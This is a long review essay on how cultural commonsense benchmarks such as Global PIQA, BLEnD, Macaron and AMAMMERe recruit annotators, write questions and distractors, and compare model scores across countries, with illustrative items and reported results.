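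Some of the annotators Miao and colleagues disqualified had used only the units of the country where they now lived. Others had pasted in irrelevant text, and the researchers do not report separate counts for the two groups. On questions about speed, they disqualified five of the seven people recruited for China and four of the nine recruited for the United States. Americans living at home had no second country whose units they might use instead, so carelessness probably explains many of the failures.

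The remaining annotators gave the expected units in 91.2 percent of the conversations set in their target countries. This figure is not a fair measure of what emigrants know, because Miao and colleagues had also removed people who got most of their answers wrong.

An emigrant who answers in Fahrenheit may still know Celsius and be answering from habit. Such habits could still spoil a commonsense dataset, since an emigrant in Chicago who is asked how much people tip may think of restaurants there. Miao and colleagues tried to prevent this by first asking where certain celebrities came from, to bring the target country to mind. Naming the country in every question is a simpler precaution. Emigrants can also give answers that the researchers did not anticipate. Some annotators gave room sizes in *jō* for Japan and *pyeong* for South Korea, local units missing from the published list of accepted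 answers.

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) compared insiders and outsiders directly, though on hate speech rather than commonsense. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada. Half were insiders, with direct experience of the subject (migration, belonging to a religious minority, or gender and sexuality). Each person rated ten ambiguous posts for harm. Insiders found the posts more relevant to their own lives (3.38 against 2.97 on a five-point scale), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ reliably.

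A short conversation about personal experience had a clearer effect. Annotators who first discussed their lives with a chatbot rated harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who did not, and they agreed with each other less. The increase was larger among outsiders. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation may have prompted people to look for harm, but they see the lower agreement as evidence against this.

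These results only weakly support using outsiders to annotate a commonsense dataset. All the annotators lived in North America, so even those without direct experience could have learned how such posts affect their neighbors. But someone who has never been to a Bangladeshi wedding cannot work out how late the bride will be just by thinking about it.

A dataset builder could check whether emigrants agree with residents about as often as two panels of residents agree with each other. The comparison would have to cover both recent and older customs, because emigrants are likely to do better on the customs they grew up with.

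### Where annotators come from

Crowdsourcing platforms let researchers recruit annotators in many countries quickly. Yerukola and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 212 annotators in 16 countries. They accepted only people with at least 20 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 90 percent, which favors people who already do a lot of online work.

A platform's membership also limits who can take part. According to Miao and colleagues, annotators on Connect live mainly in English-speaking countries, so a search there for Iranians or Brazilians will mostly find emigrants. *BLEnD* (2024), a dataset of everyday knowledge, includes Amharic and Hausa, but neither is a main language in the eight countries for which it recruited on Prolific.

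Recruiting annotators through platforms is similarly difficult in Ghana. A platform can supply only people who have registered and can receive its payments, and tasks in English exclude many people with little schooling. It is unclear which of these obstacles matters most in Ghana. Acquaye, An and Rudinger relied on 241 Ghanaian and American volunteers for their dataset.

Universities can supply speakers of languages that are rare on platforms, and researchers can meet with students to clear up misunderstandings. Lin and colleagues recruited their volunteers from universities and industry research labs. The drawback is that the pool is young and educated. All six annotators for *VideoNorms* had bachelor's degrees and were between 25 and 29. Such a group can describe dating and exams from experience, but may have to guess about mortgages or retirement.

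Small pools can also be unbalanced in gender and age. In *JuICE*, 13 of the 14 annotators for Bangladesh were men, while nine of the ten for South Korea were women. Most annotators in both pools were under 25. Some of the difference between the two countries' answers could therefore be due to the annotators' gender rather than their country.

Some projects offer contributors coauthorship, as Global PIQA did for its question writers. This gives them credit and a reason to be careful, but it appeals mainly to researchers and students, since people outside universities have little use for a scientific publication.

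Local professional networks can reach different people. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), anthropologists interviewed independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to check that they knew their local communities, and recruited 13. Fact-checkers suit a project on extreme speech because they encounter it in their work. For a dataset on everyday customs, a builder might instead recruit through schools, clinics or farming cooperatives, and provide an interviewer for people who do not read easily.

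Local recruitment can cost less than crowdsourcing once discarded work is counted. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost from the advertised $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones, compared with $68.75 for local students. The students were also more accurate, at 80.8 percent compared with 68.5 percent for the crowd workers, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

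### Pay and consent

Yerukola and colleagues paid annotators $12 an hour, and Miao and colleagues paid $15. Tonga and colleagues paid the minimum wage of each annotator's country for about three hours' work. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used an institution's rates for short-term consultants, which vary by country and consultant level.

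A single international rate gives equal pay for equal work, but the money is worth more in poorer countries, so people there, or people pretending to be there, have a stronger reason to misstate their background. Paying the local minimum wage weakens that incentive but offers little to skilled workers or busy parents. Unpaid projects depend on people with spare time. The rate therefore affects who answers the questions, and dataset builders should publish it along with the annotators' ages and education.

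Consent should cover publishing annotators' personal details as well as their answers. Readers need to know annotators' religion, region and schooling to judge whom they represent, but in a panel of three these details can identify someone. *GENDIS* had three annotators per country, so it reported backgrounds by country team and left out sensitive characteristics.

They also made the background questionnaire voluntary. Eight of the nine annotators completed it, and the researchers filled in the ninth person's characteristics from their own knowledge. This somewhat undermined the principle of voluntary disclosure, so entering "not stated" would have been better.

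### Qualifying tests and planted questions

Annotators take a qualifying test before the main work. During the main work, they also answer some questions with known answers, usually without warning. Both checks catch people who have misunderstood the task or are clicking at random, but how well they work depends heavily on the number and form of the questions.

Yerukola and colleagues tested candidates on five pairs of pictures, with three possible labels for each picture. To pass, candidates had to label both pictures correctly in at least four pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass less than once in a thousand attempts.

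Tonga and colleagues planted five items in each set and also required four correct answers, but their annotators made yes-or-no judgments. If annotators made one such judgment per planted item, a random guesser would pass about 19 percent of the time.

The same test can reject honest people. An annotator who has a 20% chance of disagreeing with the expected answer to each planted item will fail about a quarter of the time if passing requires at least four expected answers out of five. Minorities are particularly at risk if the planted items concern customs.

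*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used examples on which annotators in an earlier round had strongly agreed, so that its test questions would be unambiguous. This works across a culture only if the earlier round included the same range of people as the final pool. If everyone in it lived in a city, the test could reject villagers who describe their own customs correctly. It is safer to test whether candidates understand the instructions and the language, and to leave disputed customs for the dataset.

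### False locations

Qualifying tests do not show where a person is. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* examines the IP addresses of participants in earlier online studies. The analysis flagged as suspicious up to about 40 percent of the data collected on Prolific between fall 2024 and winter 2025. Five standard quality checks had missed the problem. A second analysis, of 4,624 participants, found better data on CloudResearch Connect and Qualtrics Edge Panels than on Prolific.

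An honest annotator may have a suspicious IP address because they connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Many people in China and Iran use VPNs to get around censorship, so a strict filter could exclude real residents of the countries that are hardest to recruit from.

Even a correct address does not show where someone grew up. Prolific checks phone numbers and internet addresses and asks participants for new video selfies at unannounced times. These checks can establish that the same person is still using an account, but they cannot confirm that she spent half her life in Kerala. Dataset builders usually have to rely on what annotators report about their own backgrounds.

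Questions about local knowledge used to help expose impostors. CloudResearch once asked participants to name an eggplant in a picture, and the answers varied by location. British people usually say "aubergine", and many Indians say "brinjal". But an impostor can now ask a language model for the local word. In a review of survey fraud, NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports that knowledge checks and open-ended questions no longer stop bots that use language models. It also warns that aggressive screening may exclude hard-to-reach people.

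### Annotators who use language models

Even an annotator with the right background may use a language model to write their answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond, but some respondents may have missed AI answers in their own data.

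Estimates of how commonly participants use language models to answer vary widely. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. Prolific reports that an internal audit in January 2026 flagged 0.8 percent of responses as containing AI-generated material. The company says its detector finds 78.9 percent of such responses, so correcting for those it misses would raise the rate to only about 1 percent.

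The two figures measure different things, since a person who has used a model once counts fully toward the first but may contribute few responses to the second. Prolific also says it removes most participants it catches. Still, the lower figure comes from a company with an interest in the result and depends on a detector whose workings the company keeps partly secret.

Answers copied from a language model are especially hard to detect in cultural questionnaires, because a multiple-choice selection or a short answer such as "bangles" doesn't show a writing style. Copied answers also do more damage here than in many other tasks. Eriksson and colleagues found that language models underestimate differences between countries, so copied answers would tend to make cultures look more alike. A model tested on the resulting dataset could then score well by matching another model's answers.

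Warnings and disabled pasting can discourage this, but a determined participant can get around both. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest short, engaging tasks and, where human answers are essential, supervised sessions. One researcher in their survey preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks. For a cultural dataset, an interviewer could also ask a few annotators to explain their answers aloud and describe the last time they saw the custom. This would take longer than an online form but would help identify people who had answered for the wrong country.

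## Writing questions from inside a culture

People recruited from a culture can write whatever questions they like, answer questions written by people elsewhere, or fill in the blanks in questions that the dataset builder supplies. Three recent datasets each used one of these methods. The more freedom the writers had, the harder it is to compare results between cultures. The datasets also took their wrong answers from different sources, which affects what their questions test.

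### Free writing

To build *Global PIQA* (2025), Chang, Arnett and colleagues invited language researchers to write two-option questions in the format of PIQA. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries took part, in 146 groups. The main part of the dataset has 100 items in each of 136 language varieties, which include dialects and alternative scripts.

The Finnish items cover saunas, log cabins and reindeer, among other topics. Here is how an invented item about the sauna would have come about:

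1. The writer picks a topic. The guidelines suggested local foods, objects, customs and folklore, and asked for questions that an average native speaker could probably answer.
2. She writes "To get more steam in the sauna, throw water on the stones" as the correct version and changes "stones" to "benches" for the wrong one. The two solutions should be as similar as possible, and the wrong one should not be absurd.
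3. A native speaker checks the item. In 92 of the 146 groups, more than one did.
4. The organizers translate it into English by machine. One of them, a native English speaker, reads the translation, drops the item if it is trivial or off topic, and otherwise marks whether it is culturally specific.
5. The organizers draw 100 items for the language, taking culturally specific ones first.
6. The writers correct the English translation and check the original once more.

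Writers for 126 of the 136 varieties completed the last step and changed 7.3 percent of the items in the original language. They fixed grammar and typing errors as well as wrong answers, and changed only 21 characters on average, so the share of wrong gold answers was probably much lower. A few problems were more serious. The Malayalam writers replaced 22 items that made no sense in Malayalam, and the organizers had earlier found two contributions in which the right and wrong solutions were often swapped.

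The groups worked in different ways. One spent a month adapting sentences its members heard from family and friends, and another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents. The Hungarian and Romanian items started out in English. Most groups (128) drafted everything by hand, but 16 began with drafts from language models. Only two of the 16 reported what share of drafts they kept, 14.6 and 22.0 percent. No group reported how many handwritten drafts it discarded, so it is unclear how much worse the models' drafts were. Dataset builders who expect a model to save work should plan to discard about four drafts in five.

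### What "culturally specific" means

The organizers marked 59.9 percent of the final items as culturally specific. The share was 40.8 percent before they gave such items priority in sampling. It varies widely by language, from 3 percent in Canadian French and 5 percent in Serbian to 100 percent in Korean, Turkish and Amharic.

An item counted as culturally specific if it described a local holiday, tradition or saying, if its answer probably varied by region, or if it contained a word that does not translate well into English, such as the name of a dish. The organizers also accepted any labels the writers had supplied. The translation test is biased against identifying English items as culturally specific, because an English item about baseball or Thanksgiving pie contains no words that are hard to put into English. Only 13 percent of the English items counted as culturally specific, and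 an organizer from Korea might well have marked more.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a reader can work out the answer to many of the marked items without knowing the dish or tradition mentioned. For example, anyone who knows that water turns to steam on hot stones can answer the sauna item. The organizers may have added to the problem by asking groups whose items were clearly not culturally specific to add or change some, and by suggesting words for food or clothing and local brand names. The easiest way to comply is to put a local dish into a question about boiling or frying. The share of items that require local knowledge is therefore below 59.9 percent, but nobody has measured it. A dataset builder could estimate it by giving the English translations to people from other countries and counting the items they get right.

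### One question for many countries

The questions in *BLEnD* also came from local people, but everyone then answered the same ones. At least two people from each of 16 countries and regions wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sports, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The researchers removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country. They phrased the rest in forms such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" and replaced "your country" with each country's name. Native speakers translated the resulting 500 questions into the local languages.

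Five people in each place then answered every question. They could give up to three short answers, or say that they did not know, that the question had no specific answer, or that it did not apply to their culture. One question asked which street food people like to eat.

| Place | Answers, with the number of people who gave each |
|---|---|
| Mexico | Tacos 5, quesadillas 3, tamales 2 |
| United States | Hot dogs 4, hamburgers 1, tacos 1 |
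| South Korea | Stir-fried rice cakes 4 |
| North Korea | Tofu rice 4, synthetic meat rice 2 |
| United Kingdom | Kebabs 2, burgers 2, fish and chips 2 |
| Algeria | Couscous 4, chakhchoukha (torn flatbread in stew) 2 |

The Algerian answers look odd because couscous is more of a family meal than a street food, but the translation probably explains them. The Arabic version uses the term *al-aklat al-shaabiya*, which means popular or traditional dishes, so the answers make sense. Something similar probably happened with a question about the most popular indoor sport. Americans named basketball, but people in Assam named the board games ludo and carrom, and one person in Northern Nigeria named riddles. A question's meaning can change when it is translated from English, and the answers alone do not show whether the custom or the wording differs.

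On average, 3.16 of the five people in a place gave the most common answer. The researchers discarded and replaced about one "I don't know" per question, and nearly two per question in Northern Nigeria. People gave this response most often to questions about sports and holidays, probably because some of these are little known outside the question writers' countries.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to 33 pairs of language and culture for a competition between AI systems. For most of the new pairs, the researchers translated the existing questions, and for a few they changed only the country, for example from the United States to Australia. Five local people again supplied the answers and could choose "does not apply to my culture", as a Bulgarian might when asked about the East Asian Mid-Autumn Festival.

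This option removes questions that don't fit a culture, but it doesn't add missing ones. People in Bulgaria, Sweden and the other new places wrote no questions, so all the topics came from writers in the original 16, and a Swede had no way to add a question about Midsummer. Builders who extend a dataset like this could ask each new group for 20 or 30 questions and send those to the earlier countries as well.

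### Shared templates

*Macaron* gave two paid freelancers from each of 20 countries 100 question templates to fill in, so that the questions would call for the same kind of reasoning in every culture. Each template is labeled with the reasoning it calls for (such as counting or cause and effect) and the part of culture it concerns.

One template lists four gifts and asks how many of them are suitable for a friend's wedding in a given country. A Chinese annotator might fill in cash in a red envelope, bedding, a clock and an umbrella. The correct answer would be two, because in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral" and "umbrella" sounds like "separate". She would then add three wrong answers and translate everything into Chinese. The question also yields one true and one false statement in each language. Three other native speakers then answer the Chinese version. If they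 disagree with the gold answer, the dataset's creators discuss the question with them and the writers, and correct the answer if necessary.

All three checkers chose the same option on an average of 90.9 percent of items, ranging from 87.0 percent in South Africa to 94.8 percent in China. But checkers can agree on a number while disagreeing about a custom, because someone who thinks the clock is suitable and the bedding is not will also answer "two".

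Annotators could skip templates that did not apply, but they must have done so rarely. The 100 templates could have produced 2,000 questions across 20 countries, and the finished dataset has 1,977. Later revisions removed some of the missing 23. Few skips were to be expected, because the creators had already removed templates that were hard to transfer. The pay of $9 for every ten completed templates may also have discouraged skipping, since a freelancer may earn nothing for the time spent thinking about a skipped template.

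Templates also determine what the questions are about. Under the guidelines, annotators were supposed to avoid obscure trivia, but one template is for questions about how many provinces are smaller than a given province, and another is for questions about how many holders of a political office met some condition. Few residents of any country could answer these without looking them up, however carefully the annotator fills in the blanks.

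### Where the wrong answers come from

For its multiple-choice questions, *BLEnD* takes distractors from other countries' answers to the same question, with no more than one from each country. *Macaron* uses distractors from the same culture as the right answer, and *Global PIQA* creates them by making a small change to the right answer. The table applies each method to South Korean street food. The first row uses real answers from *BLEnD*, and the other two rows are invented.

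| Source of the distractors | Right answer | Distractors | What the test-taker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | Stir-fried rice cakes | Hot dogs, tacos, falafel | Which dish is Korean |
| The same culture | Stir-fried rice cakes | Seaweed soup, ginseng chicken soup, cold buckwheat noodles | Which Korean dish people buy on the street |
| A small change to the right answer | Simmer the rice cakes in chili sauce | Simmer the rice cakes in sweet bean soup | How Koreans make the dish |

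A test-taker can get the first question right by ruling out the foreign dishes, but such questions can still show whether a model defaults to one country's customs. If it picks hot dogs for Korea and six other countries, it is probably giving American answers regardless of the country. A high score shows only that the model can match customs to countries.

The competition results suggest that foreign distractors make questions much easier. GPT-4.1, which Ousidhoum and colleagues used for comparison, correctly answered 57.0 percent of the English short-answer questions about Bulgaria and 99.2 percent of the multiple-choice ones. Some of this difference has other causes. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions without a typical answer, and a short answer counts as correct only if it matches a recorded answer almost word for word. When one team had people grade its Persian answers,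 its score rose by 18 percentage points. Even if the Bulgarian score rose as much, it would still be more than 20 points below the multiple-choice score.

Distractors from neighboring countries would be harder to rule out. When GPT-4 gave a foreign answer to a question about North Korea, it was usually a South Korean one. But neighbors also share customs, so an answer from one is more likely to be correct in the other. Answers can overlap even between countries with different cuisines. Tacos were the most common Mexican answer, but one of the five Americans named them too, so they would be an unfair distractor in the American question. For the extension, annotators therefore reviewed every finished item and flagged any with more than one correct option.

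Distractors from the same culture do not work for every question. One template in *Macaron* gives a surname and asks which country the person was probably born in. The options are countries, so three of them must be foreign. Another asks which author belongs to a culture's literature, so a distractor from the same culture would be a second right answer. These were the two easiest templates, with average scores of 92.5 and 85.7 percent across 21 models. The hardest templates all involve counting, so the source of the distractors is only one reason some templates are harder than others.

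Distractors can help a test-taker even when they come from the same culture. *Macaron* shows how much by also having models judge true and false statements without seeing the other options. The chance of judging both statements correctly by guessing is 25 percent, the same as for a question with four options. The commercial models that reason at length before answering got about 82 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but judged both statements correctly for only 62 percent of them. Part of the gap may come from models answering "true" or "false" too often. The rest suggests that the models often recognized the best of four options without being sure that it was true.

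None of the three projects gave test-takers the same question once with foreign distractors and once with local ones. That comparison would separate the effect of the options from that of the topic, and it would take little extra work for a builder who already has answers from several countries.

### Researchers as writers

*Global PIQA* argues that researchers who speak a language have both the expertise and the motivation to write good items for it, while paid outside annotators have little incentive to work carefully. Its organizers therefore prefer coauthorship to payment. They also offered feedback on early drafts and worked with groups whose items fell short instead of simply rejecting the items.

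The evidence that coauthors write better items is thin. In 12 language varieties, 15 native speakers answered items without seeing the gold answers. They averaged 95.1 percent correct, and none scored below 91 percent. Most of these checks were the writers' own idea, and groups that check their work may also write better items. The paid freelancers for *Macaron* seem to have done about as well. If each of the three checkers had independently chosen the most popular option 97 percent of the time, all three would have agreed on about 91 percent of items, which is close to the actual figure. The two results are not strictly comparable, since one measures agreement with the gold answer and the other measures agreement between checkers, but they give no reason to think paid writers are careless.

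Coauthorship has a clearer advantage after the writing is finished, because coauthors are easier to reach when mistakes are found months later. Without them, the late check of 126 language varieties would have been expensive, and the nonsensical Malayalam items might have gone unnoticed.

Even careful researchers may write questions that don't reflect what ordinary people know. Chang and colleagues describe their items as snapshots of the people who wrote them, which may not represent whole cultures. Writers who choose their own topics also favor some over others, as the Italian and Israeli writers did for another dataset, CulturalBench. A computer scientist in Lagos may know how to make pounded yam but not how to store yams through the dry season, and will tend to write about making pounded yam.

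Collecting answers from other people only partly solves this problem. *BLEnD* did not require its annotators to be researchers, but the people who led the work in each language were mostly academics who spoke good English. The five annotators for a country also sometimes came from the same area. For North Korea, the researchers found very few annotators, and a South Korean scholar of the North's language took the place of a native coauthor.

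Reading items to grandparents is a simple way to find unnatural wording and outdated customs, and it is better suited to this than another check by a colleague. A stronger test would be to give the items to people from the same culture who have not been to university and do not live in a large city. If they do much worse than the writers' colleagues, the items are testing an educated minority's knowledge. The test would also show whether the writers had followed the guidelines, which asked for questions that an average native speaker could answer.

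### Comparing scores across cultures

Chang and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some averaged over 90 percent across languages but scored very low in a few. To allow direct comparison, the organizers had also written a second set of 103 items with as little cultural content as possible. Native speakers checked machine translations of these items in 131 language varieties. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent on this set in English and 32 percent in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. The items have four options, so 32 percent is little better than guessing. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model tested, averaged 88.1 percent in European languages and 60.5 percent in those of sub-Saharan Africa.

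The table shows the best score any model achieved in six languages. The freely written items have two options, so guessing scores 50 percent on them.

| Language | Local items marked culturally specific | Best score, translated items | Best score, freely written items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisian Arabic | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Mandarin (simplified script) | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Isoko (Nigeria) | 40% | 60% | 96% |
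| Lingala (Congo) | 53% | 92% | 72% |
| Sundanese (Indonesia) | 6% | Not tested | 70% |
| Burushaski (Pakistan) | 77% | Not tested | 59% |

Chang and colleagues read the drop in Lingala, from 92 to 72 percent, as a sign that models know the language better than the culture. This is plausible, and the drop is too large to be due to chance, although a score based on 100 items has a margin of error of about nine points. But the same reasoning would imply that the models know Isoko culture much better than the Isoko language, and it is hard to see how a model could answer questions about local customs in a language it barely understands. The Isoko items are probably easier or contain clues in their wording. Similarly, the Lingala items might be unusually hard or have more wrong gold answers.

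The Sundanese results show the same pattern. The best score is only 70 percent, although almost none of the items are culturally specific, while the best model got every Tunisian item right, although all of them are culturally specific. A low score on freely written items is therefore a good reason to check the items, but weak evidence that models know less about one culture than another. There is little left to measure at the top of the range, where the best model did about as well on the simplified-script items as a native speaker of Mandarin, who got 95 percent right.

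Shared questions make comparison easier but leave out much of what is distinctive about each culture. The organizers dropped six of the 109 items written for the translated set, some because translation made them ambiguous. One of the dropped items depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The Ekpeye version omits two more items because the language has no words for north, south, east and west.

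Making questions comparable across countries also changed the mix of topics in *BLEnD*. *BLEnD* left a question out of the multiple-choice version for every country if anyone in any country had said it did not apply. One person out of about 80 could therefore remove a question about a custom that mattered in the other 15 places. Family questions are 13 percent of the short-answer questions but only 3 percent of the multiple-choice questions about the United States, while the share of food questions rises from 21 to 33 percent. The main reason may be that a question can produce several multiple-choice items if there are enough different answers from other countries to use as options, and dishes vary more than family outings do.

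The competition scores also vary widely by place. On short answers, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent, ranging from 31.2 percent for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2 percent for Singapore in English. On multiple-choice questions, the best team, which used GPT-5 mini, averaged 94.8 percent and ranged only from 87.2 percent for Saudi Arabia to 99.5 percent for Bulgaria. The multiple-choice results alone would suggest that the models could answer nearly any question about everyday life in all these places. These figures cover only the new countries, because some systems had nearly perfect scores on the old ones. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that newer models had been trained on the original answers, which have been public since 2024.

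Templates should in principle give the fairest comparison, since the reasoning stays the same and only the content changes. In *Macaron*, each question also exists in both English and the local language, so a difference between the two scores cannot come from the topic. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored 89.5 percent in English and 89.1 percent in the local languages. Models with downloadable weights averaged 60.4 percent in English and 53.6 percent in the local languages, with the largest drops in languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu. This comparison isolates the effect of language well, but it is a weaker measure of which cultures the models know best, because one annotator may have filled a template with a famous festival and another with an obscure one.

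Dataset builders should let members of a culture write questions freely if the goal is to find out what models do not know about that culture. Comparing cultures requires shared questions. A dataset can include both kinds, as *Global PIQA* does, but questions in both sets should have the same number of answer options, and the shared set should cover everyday customs as well as physical facts. Each culture should also contribute questions to the shared set. If a question applies in only 10 of 20 countries, it can be kept for those 10, and any two countries can be compared on the questions that apply in both.

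## Rewriting questions with Ghanaian and U.S. participants in three rounds

Dataset builders can also take existing questions and rewrite them for another culture. Acquaye and colleagues did this to build AMAMMERe (Akan for "culture"), a dataset about Ghana and the United States. The questions come from CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA, but volunteers from both countries wrote new answers, rated them and chose the best of four. The finished dataset has 175 multiple-choice questions in English, each in three versions, for a total of 525.

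### One question about coins in three versions

The study's first author, Christabel Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, selected 200 questions whose gold answers Ghanaians seemed likely to reject. Of these, 77 came from CommonsenseQA, 70 from PIQA and 53 from Social IQa.

CommonsenseQA and PIQA questions had no background text, so the researchers wrote a general context for each. For a CommonsenseQA question about coins, the context was about ways of saving them. Social IQa questions already had a context, and the researchers removed names and places from it. They then wrote three versions of each question. The coin question has an unspecified version, an American version that mentions pennies and a Ghanaian version that mentions pesewas, Ghana's small change.

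The currency words are implicit markers, and the names in a question about serving chicken are too. In that question, the Johnson family's Christmas meal became the Owusu family's Bronya meal (Bronya is the Akan word for Christmas). Of the 350 final questions with a marker, 200 have an explicit one and 150 have an implicit one.

As with the soup question, each version with a marker has its own gold answer. All three versions have the same options, so if a model changes its answer, the question's wording must be the reason.

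The Ghanaian and American versions differ in gendered wording as well as in their markers. Feedback from a preliminary survey suggested that gender-neutral pronouns could confuse Ghanaian readers, so the researchers used gendered pronouns in the Ghanaian versions and neutral terms in the American ones. This makes the questions more natural but can also change their meaning. For example, if people in Ghana expect different things of husbands and wives, replacing "they" with "she" gives readers extra information.

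### Writing, rating and choosing the answers

The 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers worked through online surveys of 25 questions each. The researchers tracked which survey set each person received and never gave anyone the same set in two rounds, so no one rated or approved their own answers.

In the first round, volunteers wrote a correct answer for their own culture and a distractor that would take some thought to rule out. They could also comment on the question. For the coin question, the correct answers were a susu box (which Ghanaians use for small savings) and a piggy bank. The distractors were an asanka (a clay bowl for grinding food) and a wishing well.

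| | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural marker | Pesewas | Pennies |
| Correct answer | A susu box | A piggy bank |
| Average rating of the correct answer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Distractor | An asanka | A wishing well |
| Options in the final question | All four | All four |

Before the second round, the researchers edited the answers. Volunteers then rated each one from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The sample surveys printed in the paper show all the answers to a question on one page, so an absurd answer, such as the Ghanaian one about frying the Christmas chicken and serving it to the dogs, could make the others look better. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how written arguments sway such ratings, avoided this by letting each person judge at most one answer to a question for each kind of argument.

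To measure agreement, Acquaye and colleagues compared how each pair of volunteers ranked the answers to a question, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two people put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average was 0.72 for Americans and 0.67 for Ghanaians. Answers like the one about the dogs raise these figures, because nearly everyone puts them last.

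For each question, the researchers then picked the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers from each country as the four options. If the two highest-rated answers were too similar in theme, the researchers moved down the list until they found a contrast, and did the same for the two lowest. They wanted a wide gap in ratings because a parallel study had found that people agree less on questions whose distractors are nearly as plausible as the gold answer.

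This rule can exaggerate differences between the countries. For example, one question about drying herbs has sun-drying as the Ghanaian answer and a food dehydrator as the American one. Many Americans might also dry herbs in the sun, but the rule would not have allowed sun-drying to be the correct answer for both countries.

In the third round, new groups of four to seven people per country chose among the four options. A question stayed only if at least 75 percent of them chose the answer their country had rated highest. This removed 50 of the 225 questions (200 original and 25 added after the first round), leaving 175. Acquaye and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 failed in Ghana, the United States or both.

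### How strict the last round was

The strictness of the 75 percent threshold depends heavily on the size of the group. In a group of four, three people are enough, but in a group of seven, six have to agree, because five would be only 71 percent. If a country were evenly divided between the gold answer and another option, a question would pass about 31 percent of the time with four people and 6 percent of the time with seven. If 80 percent of the country preferred the gold answer, it would pass 82 percent of the time with four people and 58 percent with seven. The Ghanaian groups tended to be larger because there were more Ghanaian volunteers, so the same rule was probably stricter for Ghana.

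Krippendorff's alpha in this round was 0.86 for Americans and 0.78 for Ghanaians. Both values are high, but it is unclear whether they cover all 225 questions or only the 175 that passed. If they cover only the 175, the filter would have produced much of the agreement.

Acquaye and colleagues suggest that Americans agreed more because the content was more familiar to them. The mix of options may also have made their task easier. An American who has never heard of a susu box or an asanka will quickly choose the piggy bank, while a Ghanaian who knows both kinds of money box has to decide between them.

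The instructions were to choose the answer that "best reflects and strongly aligns with your culture", which may have determined some of these choices. A Ghanaian who keeps coins in a piggy bank could reasonably choose the susu box because it is more distinctively Ghanaian. The answer key may therefore record what people consider typical of their country, which can differ from what they do.

### What the volunteers could and could not change

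The volunteers influenced the answers more than the questions. They supplied the right and wrong answers, and their ratings and votes determined which ones were kept. In the first round, some also suggested other ways of phrasing a question or gave several answers, which showed the researchers where the wording was ambiguous. In response, the researchers created the 25 additional questions and contexts, which made up a ninth survey set.

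It is unknown how much the suggestions improved the questions, because the paper does not show an original question next to its revision or say how many of the 25 were among the final 175. Overall, 78 percent of the questions were kept after the last round. A higher rate for the 25 than for the original 200 would be good evidence that the suggestions helped, and the researchers must already have the numbers to check this.

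The volunteers could not choose the topics or write the original questions. This matters most when the premise of a question is foreign. One Ghanaian question asks how Kojo can make Bronya (Christmas) feel more magical for his family. The options include decorating a tree, going to the North Pole and leaving bite marks in the cookies for Santa. The gold answer is to make sure there is enough food, drink and games, which reflects how Acquaye and colleagues describe Christmas in Ghana. Local names and answers can make such a question answerable, but someone writing about Ghana from scratch might never have asked how to make Christmas "magical" for children.

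In the last round, participants could explain their choice and rate their confidence in it, but the sample survey had no option for "none of these" or "this does not apply". Annotators for Ousidhoum and colleagues had more freedom when they checked finished questions. They could suggest replacements for weak options, and could propose a better answer if all four options were wrong.

The researchers also had the final say on wording. They corrected grammar, anonymized names, matched tenses, added "a" or "an", made answers start the same way, such as with a verb, and worked details from the question into all the answers. Otherwise, a model could learn to recognize the Ghanaian answers or the correct answers by their style.

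Acquaye and colleagues expected the later rounds to catch any edit that changed an answer's meaning, but those rounds could only catch edits that made an answer wrong, not edits that changed its meaning but left it acceptable. For example, one Ghanaian answer to the chicken question in the sample rating survey was to deep fry the chicken and serve it with a rice dish. In the last round, the corresponding option began with cutting the chicken into pieces. The new version is probably just as true, but it is not exactly what people had rated. Showing each edited answer to its writer would have been a simple way to catch such changes.

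### How models did in 2024

Acquaye and colleagues tested eight models, all now far behind current ones. They fine-tuned two small ones, BERT and RoBERTa, on the original datasets and tested the other six without further training. The table gives results for five of the eight when all four options were available.

| Model | Unspecified version: American answer | Unspecified version: Ghanaian answer | American version: correct | Ghanaian version: correct |
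|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 69% | 23% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama2-70B | 59% | 30% | 67% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 31% | 65% | 48% |
| Gemma-7B | 57% | 28% | 62% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 45% | 32% | 44% | 34% |

Every model chose American answers more often than Ghanaian ones when the question had no marker, and did better on the American versions than on the Ghanaian versions. Markers did help, since Llama3-70B, the strongest model, chose the Ghanaian answer for 60 percent of the Ghanaian versions and 18 percent of the American ones.

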